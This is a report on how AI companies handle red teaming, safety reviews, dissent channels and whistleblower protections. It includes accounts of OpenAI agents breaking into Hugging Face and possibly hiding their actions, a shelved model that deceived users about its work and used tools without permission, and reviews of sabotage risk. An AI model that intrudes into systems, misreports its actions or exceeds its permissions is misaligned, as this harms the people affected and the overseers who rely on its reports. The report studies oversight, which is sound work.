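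A red team's brief affects how much a clean report should reassure a company. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its monitor has a serious gap, and a red team attacking the monitor would find such a gap 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a gap drops to about 5% by Bayes' rule. If the company had instead told the team to look for dangerous medical advice, the team would have had no chance of finding the gap, and a clean report would leave the probability at 20%.

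"The red team has looked at it" is an incomplete answer to an objection. The objector should ask to see the red team's brief and ask which attacks could have succeeded if the objection were right.

### Conditions for a useful red team

Much of the advice on running red teams comes from the military. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) set out how the Department of Defense could get more value from red teams. The board defined them broadly, to include people playing devil's advocate as well as people playing the enemy.

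*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* describes three levels at which red teams can work. They can challenge assumptions and visions at the strategic level, a commander's war plan at the operational level, and units in training or programmes in development at the tactical level. Trying to trick a chatbot is tactical work, so a company with 50 people doing it may still have nobody assigned to examine a strategic objection, such as that the company is building agents faster than it can learn to monitor them.

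The board thought red teams were effective and that the department underused them. It wanted red teams that were independent but accountable, and a culture that supported internal criticism. It also asked for carefully chosen staff, close interaction with the people whose work the team criticises, good timing, and serious consideration of the results.

Some of these conditions conflict. A reviewer from outside the team has less to lose from a delayed launch, but may not know which logs exist or which engineer to ask. Reviewers can learn this by working closely with the team, but then they may find it harder to write a damning report about people they know. Timing is also difficult, because there may be no finished system to attack early on and no time to fix what the red team finds a week before launch.

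In *Red Team* (2015), the national security researcher Micah Zenko argues that a red team's success depends most on the boss, who has to want the team, give it access and be willing to act on bad news. He describes a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration that repeatedly got weapons and mock bombs past airport screeners in the years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The team was skilled and its results were clear, but the agency did little about them.

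"Serious consideration" is hard for others to verify because it need not leave a record. If decision-makers have to answer each finding in writing before the decision takes effect, others can check their answers. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training runs include a rule of this kind, which requires the training team to respond to the dissenting report.

A written answer matters most when the red team argues against a plan. People tend to discount a critic who is playing a role, as Nemeth's experiments on devil's advocates showed. Red teams that attack a system have less of this problem, because a working attack is just as convincing when it was someone's job to find it.

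### AI red teaming since 2024

Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found that people used "red teaming" for activities with different purposes, methods and targets, and that the purpose was often vague. What happened to the results also varied, including whether anyone published them or had to fix the problems. They thought red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them safer.

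By 2026, failing some tests could block a model's use. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. The company also ran internal and external tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

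An evaluation that can block internal use is better than one that only informs a launch decision, because a model can do damage before its release. The vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticised can still be a problem. A company may report thousands of hours of red teaming, nearly all of it on jailbreaks, when the objection is that the model misbehaves without a malicious user prompting it.

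The US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A presidential order in June then created a voluntary 30-day window in which security agencies could review the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

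In August the White House said it had no plans to publish the framework it would use to vet models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There are decent reasons to keep security tests secret, since a published test can help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass it. But most employees can't tell whether a secret framework covers their objection, so being told that the government has tested a model does little to answer it.

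### Two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic tried out a process for reviewing its own safety arguments. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible", in the words of METR (2025).

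Anthropic had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an independent evaluator, review its report (Anthropic, 2025). It gave METR an unredacted copy and other internal materials, answered METR's questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees.

METR also saw an unredacted draft of the internal team's review. This protects internal critics, because a company can't quietly soften their criticism after an outsider has read it. An organisation that already has an internal red team could easily copy this step.

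METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk, but both reviews raised concerns. Anthropic said that the team behind the report largely agreed with the reviews and saw many ways to improve the report and the company's safeguards, some of which it listed in an appendix. The team did not accept every concern. It thought that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, which it described as involving "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions", but it chose to publish without waiting for agreement.

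Anthropic released the report, with some passages redacted, together with both reviews, so readers could see where the reviewers disagreed with the company and judge the arguments for themselves. Publishing an unresolved objection is better than issuing a joint statement that leaves it out. But a published disagreement can stay unresolved indefinitely unless somebody has the job of settling it.

The LessWrong commentary *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* praises METR for interviewing an employee to verify many of Anthropic's claims, and suggests this should calm fears that companies lie about their safety tests. That is too optimistic. An interview can expose a careless claim, but an employee could mislead METR in person as well as in writing. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer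 trying to game the review.

The release of Opus 4 also did not depend on the review's result. The model had been on sale since May, and Anthropic had decided that it fell below the capability threshold at which its policy would have relied on such a report. The reviewers could still improve the argument and the process for next time.

The process continued in 2026 with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic responded to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one. METR promised a new review if any changes materially affected its opinions.

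Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, to help assess how far AI could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed response options. METR also wrote separate reviews of the report as it stood and of the report with the changes METR expected, and explained how the two differed. Outsiders can use documents like these to trace a reviewer's criticism and the company's response.

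Reviewers of a safety case have to be careful because companies can revise a document more easily than a system. If a reviewer doubts that a monitor is reliable, the company might improve the monitor, or it might just replace "reliable" with "generally reliable", which also makes the document more accurate but doesn't make anyone safer.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues began on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why.

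They planned to spend two days there but ended up spending six. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and again on 15–16 August to work with a more complete set of transcripts.

| | First two visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts provided | About 285 | A further, overlapping set of 1,196 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Searched for signs of the intrusion | Searched for use of the agents' main message board |

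The early transcripts were a poor basis for judging how the agents usually behaved, because OpenAI had looked for transcripts of agents involved in the break-in. To check how complete the final set was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

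The return visits corrected mistakes as well as filling gaps. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after two days, they would have unknowingly published a less accurate account.

The investigators still couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers as well. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

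The investigation covered seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The two parties agreed that everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents had got into its systems. They also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the fixes it planned to prevent a repeat.

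Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the incident. Because of its limits, the investigation could not establish whether they had been right about the safeguards or whether OpenAI had since fixed the problem. The dates in scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start.

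Commenters on LessWrong questioned whether the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was independent. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could remove text from it and refuse access next time.

The investigators disclosed most of the facts behind this criticism. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

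The outside reviewers stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the report. The findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that it did not control them. The analysis can fairly be called independent, but OpenAI chose its topic.

METR had already called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Agreeing the scope of an investigation before an incident would help, because a company that already has an idea of what investigators will find is poorly placed to decide what they should examine.

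### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

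Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up something of value, because the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, and the launch was only days or weeks away. This is good evidence against the view that pressure to launch always determines what OpenAI does.

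These researchers could point to poor test scores, unlike the testers who felt uneasy about the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will act on a measured regression in a finished model. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to a worry that nobody has built a test for.

The test results also can't show how the discussion went. OpenAI may have fixed a passing score in advance, and nobody argued when the model missed it. Or a few researchers may have had to argue for weeks with managers who wanted to release the model with a warning. To credit the process as well as the decision, an outsider would need to know who first raised the concern, what others said against it, and whether the standard was set before the results came in. The answers would help predict what OpenAI will do the next time a model narrowly fails or passes.

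### Auditors by the end of the year

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and the staff who oversee them should have enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

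The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then committed to.

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
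| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls, and tried to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committee commitment is also weak, because a company only has to aim to hold the meeting.

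Still, these commitments could help objectors more than any of the reviews above, depending on what the auditors are hired to do. An auditor hired to check that a company has written its standards will probably confirm that it has. If the auditor can also read the minutes of launch reviews, it can check what happened to the objections recorded in them.

An auditor wouldn't need to read every objection. If a company sidelines 30% of its objections, a random sample of ten will include at least one sidelined objection about 97% of the time. The auditor has to draw the sample, however, because the company could easily choose ten objections that it handled well.

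The company hires the auditor and can presumably replace it, so the auditor has a reason to be agreeable. Having the auditor report directly to the independent board committee would reduce this problem, particularly if management couldn't dismiss the auditor without the committee's consent. The internal safety teams need similar support. If they could only monitor, they would be in the same position as ethics staff at technology companies, who have often had plenty of goodwill but no authority over a launch.

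### Who can delay a release, and who must answer

Reviewers can seldom delay a release themselves. They usually report to someone who can, so an objector should find out who that person is and whether he or she is required to reply.

| Review | Who commissions it | Who sees the results | Who can delay a decision because of it | Who must answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team attacking a system | Usually the company | The company, and the public if it chooses | Company leaders, or a rule that blocks a model after a failed test | Depends on the company's rules |
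| Dissenting report on a training run, under OpenAI's guidelines | OpenAI | The training team and the executives reviewing the run | Any of those executives, by veto | The training team |
| Reviews of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Anthropic | The public, with some redactions | Nobody, because no release depended on it | Nobody under a binding rule, though Anthropic responded publicly |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | OpenAI in full, the public with redactions | Nobody, because it examined a past incident | Nobody under the published terms |
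| Alignment tests on GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a public summary | OpenAI, which cancelled the release | OpenAI's own decision-makers |
| US government review before release | The government, if the company takes part | The government and the company | The company, because the government can't block a launch | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary |
| External audit under the 2026 accord | Each company | The company; the accord doesn't promise publication | The company | Nobody under an enforceable rule, though a board committee should review compliance |

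## Dissent channels and the duty to answer

Red teams and auditors examine the questions a company gives them. When a manager or meeting does not resolve an employee's own objection, the employee needs a way to take it to someone who has to respond. Organisations provide this through formal routes called dissent channels. Some have elaborate procedures with panels and appeals, and others consist only of an email address.

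### What a channel must do

Five rules make it hard for an organisation to receive an objection and then drop it.

1. The objector submits the objection in writing and keeps a dated copy. Nobody can then describe it later as milder than it was.
2. Someone other than the original decision-maker examines it. Otherwise the chair who approved a launch would be judging their own decision.
3. The examiner has a deadline, and somebody else has to approve any extension.
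4. The objector receives a reply with reasons. "We have reviewed your concern and taken appropriate steps" doesn't count, because an organisation could send it without looking at any evidence.
5. The organisation protects the author from dismissal, and also from quieter penalties such as a poor appraisal or a transfer to dull work.

If the researcher in the original launch review had used such a channel the evening before the release, the company, with 30 days to answer, could have followed all five rules and still replied four weeks after the agent reached customers. So a channel also needs a rule on whether to delay the decision until the objection is answered. The established models mostly leave this to managers.

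### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to concur, and managers must then consider the disagreement before the agency settles its position. After that, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". Staff can also ask to see any manager, up to the chairman, though an informal conversation is enough in the vast majority of cases, according to the NRC (2014).

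Under the NRC's directive on differing professional opinions (2023), the submitter fills in a form that states the agency's position, their own view, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't adopt it, and alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, complexity and importance for safety, and can suggest people for the panel that will review it.

| Step | Who is responsible | Goal in business days |
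|---|---|---|
| Screen the submission | The programme manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | The submitter and the decision-maker, with the programme manager's help | 10 |
| Set up a panel | The programme manager, the director of enforcement, the decision-maker and the submitter | 10 |
| Review the issue and report | The panel, normally three people | 75 |
| Decide and give reasons | Usually the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document | 30 |

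These goals add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, which is also the NRC's goal for the whole process. Only the director of enforcement can extend it. The goal for an appeal is another 77 business days.

Several details of the panel review would suit an AI company. One member normally comes from the submitter's list. The chair usually works in another office and can't be the submitter's boss or boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. Members must have enough time for the work, which many people responsible for an objection at a technology company lack.

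The panel also writes a short summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it before the review proceeds. The panel should ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives. This helps counter the habit of responding to an objection by describing the person who raised it.

The panel's independence is limited because its conclusions don't bind the decision-maker, who often heads the office that took the original position. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal.

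Dissenters sometimes persuade the panel. In 2017, NRC inspectors found five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and an NRC staff member filed an opinion disputing them. The panel agreed that the NRC had lacked justification for its actions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. A separate panel had also sided with a dissenter who complained that the NRC was too lenient about safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. Panels can therefore fault the agency for being too strict as well as too lax, but these two cases don't show how often they agree with dissenters, because an advocacy group chose them.

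The result was different for Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2013 he argued that the plant no longer met the earthquake requirements of its licence, because geologists had found another fault nearby. The agency disagreed and rejected his appeal in 2014, in a case that took more than a year. Because the NRC gave its reasons in writing, Peck was overruled rather than sidelined, in this report's terms, and his critics and supporters could argue about those reasons in public.

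It is harder to establish how the NRC treats people who file. The directive prohibits reprisals, and a manager can submit an opinion for someone who wants to stay anonymous, although the agency can't guarantee anonymity. The directive cites a 2018 NRC study of reprisal and the "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns as one reason for its latest revision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reported on a structured attempt to improve both formal routes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop in June 2025 where former commissioners, managers and staff were still discussing improvements, so even this carefully designed system evidently had problems after decades of practice.

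The NRC's enforcement office can ask the inspector general how many people have alleged reprisals, how many of those allegations led to an investigation, and how many the investigators substantiated. An AI company could publish the same three numbers without identifying anyone.

### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after the *Columbia* accident. Under those rules, staff can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. Formal dissent is for disagreements important enough to need prompt review by more senior managers.

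The two sides first write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations. They present this together to the next level of management. If the dissenter still disagrees, the case can continue upwards, as far as NASA's administrator. When time is short, the two sides can present the case orally and complete the paperwork afterwards.

On the night before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers' objection became milder each time someone passed it up. Having both sides present the case together guards against this, because a senior manager who hears them at once is less likely to learn only that some people were worried about the weather. NASA also has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health who don't answer to the project manager, so a dissenter can find an ally whose career doesn't depend on the project's schedule.

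The process still requires someone to dissent formally in front of colleagues, and the next manager up may want the launch just as much as the last one. NASA doesn't appear to publish how many formal dissents it receives, so outsiders can't tell how often people dissent or what happens to them afterwards.

NASA's Starliner investigation gives some idea of the conditions in which people had to make decisions. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft developed faults on its first crewed flight, and two astronauts had to stay on the International Space Station for months. NASA released its findings in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the category that also includes *Challenger* and *Columbia* (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026).

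Astronomy reports that witnesses described yelling in meetings and said people ignored dissenting views. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the spacecraft had design faults but that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware". The Space Review reports that he blamed decision-making and leadership.

The witnesses' complaints show that a team treated dissent badly even though a good written procedure had been in force for well over a decade. People may not start a formal process if colleagues are shouting at them for disagreeing. The complaints concern meetings, so they don't show whether anyone used the formal process or, if so, what answer that person received.

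### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Employees can use it to send dissenting views on foreign policy to the department's leaders. The Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state, manages the channel. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, that office should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The manual also prohibits reprisals.

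This meets most of the five rules on paper. The examination is the weak point because there is no panel and no agreed summary of the issue. The people who draft the reply work for the secretary, who may have set the policy.

Diplomats sent 123 dissent messages between 1971 and 2011, or about three a year. These rarely changed a policy soon after arriving, though some have seemed wiser in hindsight. In one of the earliest, sent in April 1971, Archer Blood and colleagues at the US consulate in Dhaka protested against American silence over mass killings by Pakistan's army. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan's government, and Blood lost his post.

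In 2016, 51 State Department officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the Obama administration did not adopt the idea. The following January, about 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". The department's rules protected the signatories from reprisals, but other diplomats probably gave more weight to his remark than to the rules.

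In July 2021, 23 employees at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American forces left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell about a month later. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read the message and responded to it. When a House committee demanded a copy, the State Department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. Committee members saw a redacted version after the committee issued a subpoena and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt.

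### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI published its policy in January 2026. The company's anonymous Integrity Line had been open since April 2024. Employees may not reveal trade secrets when they raise a concern, unless the law protects the disclosure (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of the company's safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm. The policy's examples include gaps in launch processes and weak monitoring. This definition is broad enough to cover nearly every objection to an OpenAI system discussed in this report.

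OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, since resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". If discussion isn't addressing a concern, the company asks employees to take it to the Compliance team, openly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance tracks the concern and reviews it with subject experts.

The two kinds of report then follow different procedures.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
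|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as an aim | No stated time |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI checks for them before assigning the case | No stated check |
| What the reviewers try to establish | The facts, and whether anyone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information |
| Update to the person who reported | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No stated time |
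| Result | An outcome and possibly discipline | Compliance may find that the decision had appropriate involvement, or may escalate the concern |

The safety review's most important weakness is that its purpose is to check procedure. Compliance has to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If an employee objects that a monitor misses scheduled scripts, Compliance could find that the head of safety approved the monitor after a full briefing and close the case, even if nobody had tested the monitor on a scheduled script.

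Reviewers could also interpret "sufficient information" in a way that leads to a much better review. On that reading, if the briefing didn't mention scheduled scripts, the decision-makers lacked information, and Compliance could send the question back to them or escalate it to senior leadership, the safety advisory group or a board committee. OpenAI could make this interpretation clear by requiring reviewers to say what evidence would have supported the objection and whether anyone looked for it.

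OpenAI says that the safety process is "not considered a formal investigation". There is a fair reason to treat the two kinds of report differently, because a disagreement about risk needn't involve wrongdoing, and an investigation could make colleagues defensive. But this doesn't explain the lack of deadlines, since the company could acknowledge a safety concern in two days without accusing anyone.

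Compliance promises to tell people who report anonymously when the review has finished. It communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate", which does not commit it to giving reasons. The protection from retaliation is stronger. It extends to people who help someone else raise a concern, and it covers subtle penalties such as isolating someone. It also applies when an employee goes to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI first.

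The Integrity Line lets Compliance exchange messages with a person without learning who they are, whereas the NRC won't accept a differing opinion from someone entirely unknown. Anonymity makes it easier to come forward, but it works poorly for the objections where a channel matters most. If only one researcher has noticed that a monitor skips certain files, the details of the objection will identify them to anyone on the team.

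### Other companies

OpenAI's policy is easier to criticise than most because the public can read it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of that policy to a designated officer, and protection from retaliation. This helps an employee who thinks Anthropic skipped a required test more than one who thinks the required test is the wrong one.

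Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, and Meta's code both encourage people to report violations and forbid retaliation. They were written for whole companies, to address bribery and harassment as much as AI, and they don't set out how anyone should examine a disagreement about a model's safety. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 mentions whistleblower protections, but the threshold is high, since they are for staff who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

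These documents may not cover every channel employees can use, since companies also have internal procedures. But an outsider can't check whether an unpublished procedure sets a deadline or requires a reply, and a new employee might not know either.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the models using the most computing power) to give certain employees an anonymous internal way to report dangers. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who made the report. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

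The monthly update is a good rule, because a manager who has done nothing has to say so every month. But the law applies only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who notices a problem, may not qualify. An employee's report also has to concern a breach of the act or a substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

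The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people. According to OpenAI's summary for its staff, it protects former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, among others. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and acknowledge a report within seven days. They then have up to three months to give feedback.

The directive defines feedback as information on what the organisation has done or plans to do, and why. That is closer to a duty to answer than anything in SB 53, which lets a company send a monthly update without explaining its reasoning. The directive also sets separate deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback, so a company can't present a prompt acknowledgement as a response.

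The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Since August 2026, these have included breaches of the AI Act. The directive may therefore not cover a sincere disagreement about whether a lawful system is safe enough.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Workers of nearly every kind, and others with a work connection |
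| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| First response | An update every month | Acknowledgement within seven days |
| Substantive response | Status of the investigation and actions taken | Actions taken or planned, with the grounds for them, within three months |
| Anonymous reports | The company must accept them | Each country decides whether companies must accept them |

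The two laws mostly cover the gravest objections and clear breaches. They would probably not help someone who objected that a chatbot had become too flattering, or the researcher worried about scheduled scripts, unless those scripts could cause damage on a huge scale. People with everyday safety disagreements still depend on what their company chooses to offer.

Existing federal whistleblower protections mostly cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud at listed companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and go to court if the department took too long. The bill would not require companies to answer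 the original concern.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Policies against retaliation are hardest to assess when a company dismisses someone who has raised concerns and says it had another reason. OpenAI has faced at least two disputes of this kind in 2026.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. Wang was a programme manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

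All three have described the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak says he was told only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says, "Talking to METR was my job". Balesni recalls being told in the exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did.

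In a joint letter, they deny leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They urge the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep working with outside evaluators. They also warn that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo it gave to NPR, OpenAI said it strongly agrees with the three employees' recommendations and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also says it remains committed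 to outside evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't described the violations in detail, possibly for legal or privacy reasons. The employees know what they did, but they may not know everything the company found. METR declined to comment.

The three dismissed employees' safety work is only weak evidence of retaliation. Nearly everyone on a safety team raises concerns, so a safety researcher dismissed for an unrelated reason would nearly always have raised one recently. OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke the same rules would be better evidence. The three would have a stronger case if OpenAI usually warned such employees instead of dismissing them.

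The *Raising Concerns Policy* can't resolve the dispute either. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct, so OpenAI could have dismissed people for either before anyone mentioned safety. It also protects people who participate in an investigation, but it doesn't specify whether that includes one run by an outside evaluator. The external bodies it names are public authorities, while METR is a private non-profit. An employee whose job is to talk to such evaluators needs written rules on what they may share, preferably agreed before the work starts.

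### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had spoken out against a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Sam Altman announced in October 2025. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and according to TechSpot's summary of the reporting, she was dismissed because of that accusation and not because of any issue she had raised.

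Beiermeister told The Wall Street Journal that the claim she had discriminated against anyone was "absolutely false", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* points out that she was dismissed soon after opposing adult mode and raising concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

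The timing of the dismissal is a reason to ask questions, but a company must also be able to investigate a discrimination complaint against a critic. Neither side's account shows whether anyone at OpenAI examined her objections to adult mode. Those objections needed an answer whether or not the complaint was true, and when she left, OpenAI lost the person best placed to notice if they didn't get one.

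OpenAI could make such cases easier to judge by having an independent board committee review any proposed dismissal of someone who had recently raised a formal concern or worked with outside investigators. The committee could see evidence that privacy rules keep from the public, and it could publish how many dismissals it reviewed and how many it stopped. This would delay some justified dismissals, and a few employees might file a concern to gain protection, so the review would need to take days rather than months.

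### Sending disagreement away

A more basic objection to dissent channels is that they let managers politely remove disagreement from a meeting. A manager can say, "If you feel strongly about this, there's a process," which sounds respectful. Everyone else can then go ahead with the launch and stop thinking about the problem while the objector fills in a form.

The State Department's record partly supports this criticism. Leaders have received and answered dissent messages for decades, often without changing course, and Ball's role as the in-house critic of the Vietnam War shows how comfortable it can be to hear dissent without acting on it.

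Written answers from a dissent channel can be audited. An auditor can read a closed case and see whether the reply addressed the objection, what evidence the reviewer looked for and how long it took, which is impossible if the objection only got a nod in a meeting. People outside the NRC could criticise its handling of the Cooper plant because they could read the panel's report. But auditing depends on access, and even a congressional committee struggled to see the Kabul message. A company that keeps its answers confidential therefore has to let someone independent read them.

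Auditing helps with later objections, but it does little for the current one if the answer arrives after the launch. Suppose an employee files an objection exactly three weeks before a launch. Even if everyone met their deadlines, the case could stand as follows on launch day.

| Route | Position after three weeks |
|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Screened, possibly in informal talks, no panel yet |
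| NASA formal dissent | Possibly decided, since the parties can present an urgent case orally |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Acknowledged, with a reply due in another three to nine weeks |
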